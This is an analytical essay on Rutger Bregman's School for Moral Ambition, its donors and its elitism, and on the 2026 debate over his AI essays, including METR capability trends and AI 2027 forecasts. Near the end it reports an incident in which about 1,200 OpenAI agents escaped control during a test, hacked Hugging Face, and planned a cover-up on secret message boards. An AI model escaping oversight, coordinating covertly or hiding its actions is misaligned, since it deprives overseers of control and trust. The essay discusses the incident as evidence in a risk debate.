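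The School responds to the suggestion that Bregman profits by saying that he gives it all proceeds from the book and from paid talks about it, about €1.75 million so far. Schwab thinks he still gains valuable publicity from a charity that taxpayers subsidise. Strunk called Bregman the School's largest funder, but the 15 founding donors together gave at least €1.5 million and perhaps as much as €4.5 million, so the School has probably received more from wealthy supporters than from Bregman.

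Schwab also pointed out that the School's website barely mentioned taxing the rich. That criticism is weaker now, since the School runs a tax fellowship whose participants may build coalitions for a global wealth tax. His worry about food is harder to dismiss. He noted that Gates had reportedly invested in meat substitutes, which the School's food programme promotes. The School itself discloses a closer connection through two board members, both also founding donors, who have invested in funds that hold sustainable protein companies. It says the board plays no part in choosing fellowship topics.

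The dispute over the School's American office began with the Dutch journalist Marieke Kuypers. According to CounterPunch's account of her findings, the American branch works from the offices of Mike Novogratz, a crypto billionaire whose firm donated $1 million to Donald Trump. The School confirms on its funding page that it pays reduced rent in Manhattan "thanks to Galaxy Gives", the Novogratz family's philanthropic organisation. The discount is a gift, and the School lists it as one, but it doesn't show that Novogratz has any say in the School's work.

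### Who would govern AI?

Naidu, Schwab, March, Fryer and Oxford Political Review never mention AI. Smus mentions it only to say that frontier AI shows promise for scientific discovery, which he considers an indirect moral contribution. A morally ambitious reader could therefore finish the book and work on speeding up AI.

The elitism charge matters more for AI than for tobacco. A Harvard graduate and a bus driver probably want much the same from a tobacco law. They might disagree about a law that delays new AI models for safety checks, because the delay would also hold back cheap medical and legal advice, and the graduate is more likely to already have a doctor and a lawyer. If most of the people who write such rules come from a few universities, they could misjudge how much delay harms everyone else.

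It is less clear how much the School would add to this problem. It has sixty American student places across all its causes, and its 58% figure includes graduates who go into technology. Some of its AI fellows might otherwise have joined an AI company. In that case, the School would be moving members of the elite from AI companies to its fellowships without adding any. But it wouldn't be bringing in anyone from outside the elite either, which fits poorly with the goal of "keeping AI from concentrating power in a few hands" that The School for Moral Ambition's *Become a Funder* lists.

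The School already recruits more broadly for its tax programme, which accepts people who are allowed to work in Kenya, Europe or North America and has host organisations in Africa. But its two programmes on European policy require citizenship or permanent residence in the EU or the wider European Economic Area. If "AI In Europe" follows the same rule, it will exclude most of the world's people.

For AI, the donor to watch is probably Coefficient Giving, not Gates. It appears on the School's list and is the largest donor to the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, according to 80,000 Hours' *Our donors*. Its main funders are Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. A graduate could get career advice from one organisation and a fellowship from the other, both partly funded by the same two people. The School's agreements are meant to keep donors out of its strategy, but a large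 funder also influences a field by deciding which organisations can afford to operate.

March's point about taxes applies almost unchanged to AI. If an engineer leaves an AI company on principle, the company will probably hire a replacement, and a company that slows down alone may lose its customers to a rival. Rules that bind every company avoid both problems. Bregman called for regulation and a citizens' movement in his Reith Lectures, so the charge of neglecting politics applies less to his position on AI than to his book. But the fellowships would still supply staff for charities and think tanks, who can draft laws but can't provide the votes needed to keep them in force.

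AI also makes it harder to leave "moral" undefined. Bregman worries about losing control of AI, the School's funding appeal is about concentrated power, and its case for "AI In Europe" is about dependence on American computing. Addressing one of these concerns can worsen another. Allowing only a few licensed companies to build the most powerful models would make development easier to supervise but concentrate power in those companies. Publishing the models for anyone to run would spread that power, but a dangerous model would then be impossible to recall. A fellow advising on a licensing law would need to know which danger the School considers worse.

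## The 2026 dispute over whether Bregman is spreading AI hype

In early June 2026 Bregman published a video called "Liberals Are The New Climate Deniers". In the written version, *An Inconvenient Truth About AI*, he told progressives that they were treating AI the way the right had treated global warming. Critics responded that he was spreading AI hype, overstating what the technology can do and so helping the companies that sell it. Reviewers of his book had had little reason to make this complaint.

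### Denial on the left

Bregman's comparison is mainly about people switching to a new objection when the old one fails. Climate deniers first said the planet wasn't warming, then that people weren't the cause, then that a remedy would cost too much. He thinks AI's critics have done the same. In 2021 the linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru called language models "stochastic parrots", machines that only imitate. When the models began passing exams, critics said no serious business would use them, and when businesses did, critics called AI a bubble.

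His equivalent of the rising line of carbon dioxide is a chart by METR, a research group that measures the length of coding tasks AI can complete on its own, based on how long a skilled person would need. That length was about 30 seconds in 2022, 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024, 6 hours in 2025 and 12 hours in early 2026. Bregman says that AI capabilities now double every three months, which would mean sixteenfold growth in a year. His own figures up to 2025 grow eight- to tenfold a year, so they double about every four months, which is still extremely fast.

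He also has a good reply to a widely shared MIT study, which reported that 95% of corporate AI pilots brought no measurable return. The 95% includes the 80% of companies that never ran a pilot. Out of a hundred companies, twenty ran a pilot and five succeeded, so the success rate among those that tried was 25%. Bregman adds that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $1 billion in January 2025 to $45 billion in May 2026. Revenue shows customers want the product, but not that the company makes a profit. He concedes that some AI companies are probably overvalued.

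Much of the essay is about power. Bregman argues that democracies grew out of taxation because rulers who needed their subjects' money and labour had to give them a voice. If machines do most of the work, he argues, their owners no longer need anyone else. He takes this idea from the researchers Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, who call it the "intelligence curse", after the resource curse of oil states.

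Bregman rejects a moratorium because companies would build their data centres in Texas or Abu Dhabi instead. He wants more AI expertise in government, treaties like those on nuclear weapons, and fast construction of data centres in Europe. The last demand is in tension with the text adapted from his Reith Lectures, where he predicted "mass resistance to the AI arms race", because building faster would make Europe another competitor in that race.

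Others had already made the charge against progressives. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* argued that the left had largely refused to engage with the subject and ceded the debate to the right. Bracy, in *The Critics are Right*, agreed that progressives risked losing the political battle and needed a consistent message. A writer at Aftermath replied to a similar essay that enthusiasm for AI came from capital, and that conservatives weren't really more techno-optimistic than the left.

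The technology journalist Brian Merchant raised a different objection when speaking to the Carnegie Endowment. He doubted that it was useful to separate critics who call AI useless from those who take it seriously, since most of the first group also take it seriously, if only because everyone else does. Workers can lose their jobs to chatbots even when the chatbots are bad.

By September, "a problem of the left" no longer described AI denial well. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026), published in the left-wing magazine The Nation, called for aggressive regulation. Eight days later, *Trump Compares AI Warnings to Past Climate Fears* (Walker, 2026) reported that Donald Trump had likened warnings about AI to the climate "hoax". Bregman's June essay is mostly aimed at people who deny that AI works, rather than those who deny that it is dangerous.

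### The June objections, and which of them survive

The most detailed reply came from louwrentius (2026), a blogger who claims to be "just a random person on the internet". *I Think Rutger Bregman & the School for Moral Ambition* calls the climate comparison a rhetorical trick. The blogger argues that a huge body of research supports human-caused climate change, whereas the idea that AI will bring a 15-hour working week rests mostly on wishful thinking. The blogger also complains that the public never had a say in how companies deploy AI, and that "if we don't, somebody else will" has always been used to excuse bad behaviour.

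The blogger had soured on Bregman earlier. In a 2024 podcast episode, Bregman openly questioned whether his co-host Jesse Frederik's investigative journalism made a difference, and the blogger has seen no independently verified evidence that the School makes one either. (Much of the rest of the post repeats the criticisms of donors and elitism.)

The dispute was small. When louwrentius submitted the post to the technology forum Hacker News, it drew about fifteen comments, several of them hostile to it. One commenter who was positive about AI and accepted that there is a climate crisis still called the comparison a false equivalence. Another found the blogger's view of AI "childish". Under Bregman's own essay, a reader objected that language models don't think and that someone who doesn't code can't judge the code they produce.

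There wasn't much public support either. The AI researchers Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Michiel Bakker backed Bregman, but few other AI safety researchers or campaigners seem to have responded. Kane generally shared Bregman's position in *Are you an AI Cheerleader, Abstainer or Strategic Redirector?*, but thought opposing data centres could allow time for better institutions. Van der Schee (2026) quoted the essay's opening in *Why smart people get AI wrong* and suggested hearing Bregman out. Ground News' *AI denial is now a problem of the Left* (2026) traces the story to the discussion site MetaFilter.

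Later results have made the doubts about what AI can do outdated. The blogger saw no scientific evidence that AI could have so large an impact, and the reader who commented under the essay thought that people had really done the work credited to AI. Bregman notes that by November OpenAI had published more than 700 papers with solutions to hundreds of open problems in mathematics.

The doubt about the working week still stands. The blogger slightly misreads Bregman, who says that shorter hours won't come automatically and that people must fight for them. But Bregman also says that a 15-hour week was technically achievable by the 1980s and didn't happen because owners and shareholders kept the gains. If so, the obstacle was never a lack of technology, and better AI doesn't remove it. AI could even make things worse, because workers won the eight-hour day partly because employers needed them,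 and under the intelligence curse theory employers would no longer need them.

The climate comparison is fair to people who denied measurable progress in AI, but not to people who doubted what would follow from that progress. Physics explains how carbon dioxide causes warming, while no comparable theory connects METR's chart to working hours or deaths.

### Two groups of experts

On 11 November Bregman published another piece, "Yes, you should panic about AI". He asks readers to imagine one group of experts who say reasonable things and have been wrong for a decade, and another who say insane things and have been right. He listened to the first group for years. During that time he laughed when ChatGPT couldn't count the r's in "strawberry", and he thought careers in AI safety were a waste of talent.

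One example from the first group is Ed Zitron, a writer who has repeatedly predicted that AI would stall and the bubble would burst. Bregman relies on the engineer Dan Luu, who checked 26 of Zitron's predictions and, by Bregman's count, found all but one wrong. Luu's *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* supports the general verdict ("wrong on roughly everything") and explains one example at length. In November 2024 Zitron called Meta a dying company, but its revenue grew by 22% in both 2024 and 2025, and by 30% in the first half of 2026. Luu doesn't work for an AI company and holds shares in them mainly through index funds.

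Zitron's score of one right answer in 26 is dreadful, but it is probably less informative than 26 independent tests would be, since by Luu's account he keeps making the same bet with a later date each time it fails. The score also covers only Zitron, and Luu thinks other critics of AI reason well. He names one, whitequark, who has a much smaller audience.

Luu's article also contains a warning for Bregman's side. In 2022 Luu reviewed the records of well-known futurists, many of whom had predicted spectacular progress, and found them about as bad. Ray Kurzweil's fans say 86% of his predictions were accurate, but Luu puts the figure at 7% for the same predictions. Luu thinks people who keep forecasting the end of AI progress are just betting the opposite way from Kurzweil.

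Zitron doesn't appear to have answered Bregman. In *The Hater's Guide To The AI Bubble*, Zitron (2025) had already denied having a hidden agenda and said he disliked the industry's financial waste and environmental destruction. His failed predictions weaken his authority on the finances but have little bearing on the environmental damage. Cory Doctorow, whose column Bregman links to for the phrase "spicy autocomplete", doesn't appear to have replied either. Jain (2026) reports in *Cory Doctorow Is Making Peace with AI* that Doctorow remains critical of AI's circular financing and isn't "freaked out" about an existential threat, so he doesn't belong to either of Bregman's groups.

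Bregman's example of the second group is Daniel Kokotajlo, whose 2021 essay "What 2026 Looks Like" predicted AI agents browsing the web and hundreds of millions of people talking to chatbots. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes the essay as "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the following four years. That is high praise for a forecast, though slightly more qualified than Bregman's "eerily prescient". Scott Alexander wrote the post to announce a new forecast that he had written with Kokotajlo and others. Bregman is right that Kokotajlo had no job in the industry when he wrote the 2021 essay. OpenAI hired him a year later, and he left in 2024.

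### Five months ahead of what?

That next forecast was *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon surpasses people. Bregman retells the version in which an AI kills most of humanity with biological weapons in 2030. He leaves out the more hopeful ending, in which developers slow down, and that is odd in an essay meant to make people act. Kokotajlo and his colleagues also explain that 2027 was their single most likely year for human-level AI when they published, and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

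Bregman writes that "we're running five months ahead" of this scenario. The figure comes from Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, which members of the same group had published the day before. They started from METR's investigation of Anthropic, which estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the extra speed. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, gives METR's central estimate as 1.9 times the earlier pace. The speed due to AI alone is then roughly:

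1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7 times the old pace

Lifland and colleagues write that if METR is right, the speed-up due to AI is five months ahead of the scenario. But METR would not be surprised by an overall speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3. With the same 80% share, the speed-up due to AI would be between 1.2 and 2.6, and at the low end it could be behind the scenario.

The 80% figure is the weakest part. METR introduced it with "we guess", as 凤凰网 points out, and called it very uncertain, but Bregman presents it as a finding and omits the condition attached to it. METR also concluded that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the change, but removed the supporting evidence from the public version of its report.

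The same forecasters had reported slower progress earlier in the year. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that the quantities they had forecast were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they raised this to about 75% in July. At 75%, a year of the scenario takes sixteen months. Both results can be true, because the February grading covered many measures of progress and the November figure covers only how much AI speeds up AI research. That speedup matters a great deal because it drives the rest of the scenario, but a five-month lead on it doesn't mean everything else is five months early too.

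The group's forecasts have also changed. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines. By November the authors all thought that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. Forecasters should change their minds when evidence arrives, but the estimate changed so much in a year that the November date can't be treated as settled.

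### From capabilities to catastrophe

A good record on AI capabilities is a reason to believe the next capability forecast. It is a much weaker reason to believe a forecast of catastrophe, because a catastrophe also requires that people lose control of the system, that safeguards fail and that great harm follows. One can write the two parts separately:

chance of catastrophe = chance of very powerful AI × chance of catastrophe if it arrives

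Suppose someone puts the first at 50% and the second at 10%, for a combined probability of 5%. After seeing Kokotajlo's record, this person might raise the first to 90%, which would bring the combined probability to 9%. Even certainty about powerful AI would raise it only to 10%, or to 1% for someone who put the second at 1%. Bregman seems partly aware of this, since he specifies that the forecasters have been right about AI *capabilities*.

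Luu's article gives a good example of a trend continuing without its predicted consequence. The biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote in 1968 that India couldn't possibly feed 200 million more people by 1980. India's population did keep growing, and eventually doubled, but the famine didn't come, because farm output grew so much that people ate more than before.

deBoer, in *The Rage of the AI Guy*, goes further and observes that everyone who has ever predicted the end times has been wrong. That is true, but nobody would be left to record a correct prediction of extinction, so the same perfect record of failure would exist whether or not the danger was real. (This defence doesn't help Ehrlich, since plenty of people would have survived his famines.) Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave another answer to a Canadian parliamentary committee, according to openparliament.ca.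 Many people who warned about past technologies were wrong, he said, but nuclear weapons turned out to be real and governments treat them very differently from the internet.

Better evidence about the second part comes from what AI systems have done. Futrelle recounts how OpenAI's agents escaped the company's control during a test in July 2026 and hacked the technology company Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents took part, and they planned the attack and a cover-up on secret message boards they had built. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside researchers who investigated, felt the incident was more than halfway to a full AI takeover. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%.

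The incident shows that agents can escape, coordinate and hide what they are doing, which people used to dismiss as science fiction. The agents weren't superhumanly intelligent and killed nobody, so the incident is still a long way from extinction. But it is a stronger argument for working on AI safety than Zitron's mistakes about Meta are.

The June essay also warns that terrorists could use AI to cause a catastrophe. Bregman recalls the Japanese cult that released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing twelve people, after failing to obtain Ebola. He thinks a chatbot could now guide such a group, and cites a study in which ChatGPT outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions about laboratory protocols. But the cult had a thirty-million-dollar laboratory and a scientist trained in virology. It may have failed to make a biological weapon because it lacked good advice, or because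 the work takes practical skill that advice can't replace.

### Calling a senator about the apocalypse

A video version of the November essay followed later that month. Foster (2026) reports in *Do we really need to panic about AI?* that it ends with an appeal to viewers to call their representatives, protest, donate to AI safety organisations and talk to people. Foster calls this "a ludicrous ending" because waving signs on a street corner seems absurdly passive if humanity may die within five years, and asks whether believers shouldn't be burning down the headquarters of OpenAI and Anthropic. Foster doesn't claim to know whether the danger is real, and worries more about hacking, lost jobs and data centres that take people's water and power.

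AI 2027 faced much the same challenge from a reader of Astral Codex Ten in 2025. Another reader asked in reply why terrorism would be the best use of anyone's next hour of work. That is the right question, because the size of a danger doesn't make every drastic response effective. Arson would injure people and turn the public against AI safety, and the companies could carry on elsewhere.

Bregman's comparison with the temperance movement also helps him because, as he points out, its activists got a ban on alcohol into the American constitution. Politicians are at least listening, since Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026, according to the AI Futures Project.

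Foster has a better point about time. A grateful reader of the June essay had already worried that capabilities double every three months while legislation takes three years or more. In three years, twelve doublings would multiply capabilities by about 4,000. On METR's measure, AI that could complete a twelve-hour task at the start could complete one requiring nearly 25 years of full-time work before the law took effect. The doubling may well slow down, and emergency laws can pass quickly, but temperance campaigners had decades. Bregman can't easily say both that 2027 may be the wildest year in history and that this kind of campaign will work in time.

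As Foster reports it, the list asks for civic action and doesn't ask anyone to change careers. That is surprising from Bregman, who wrote *Moral Ambition* and two months earlier had named AI safety as a cause for the School's student fellows. It makes sense for a video, since most viewers can phone a representative but few can become AI researchers. The June essay came closer to the School's usual message, with its demand for "way, way more AI expertise and talent inside the government", which would require people to leave other jobs.
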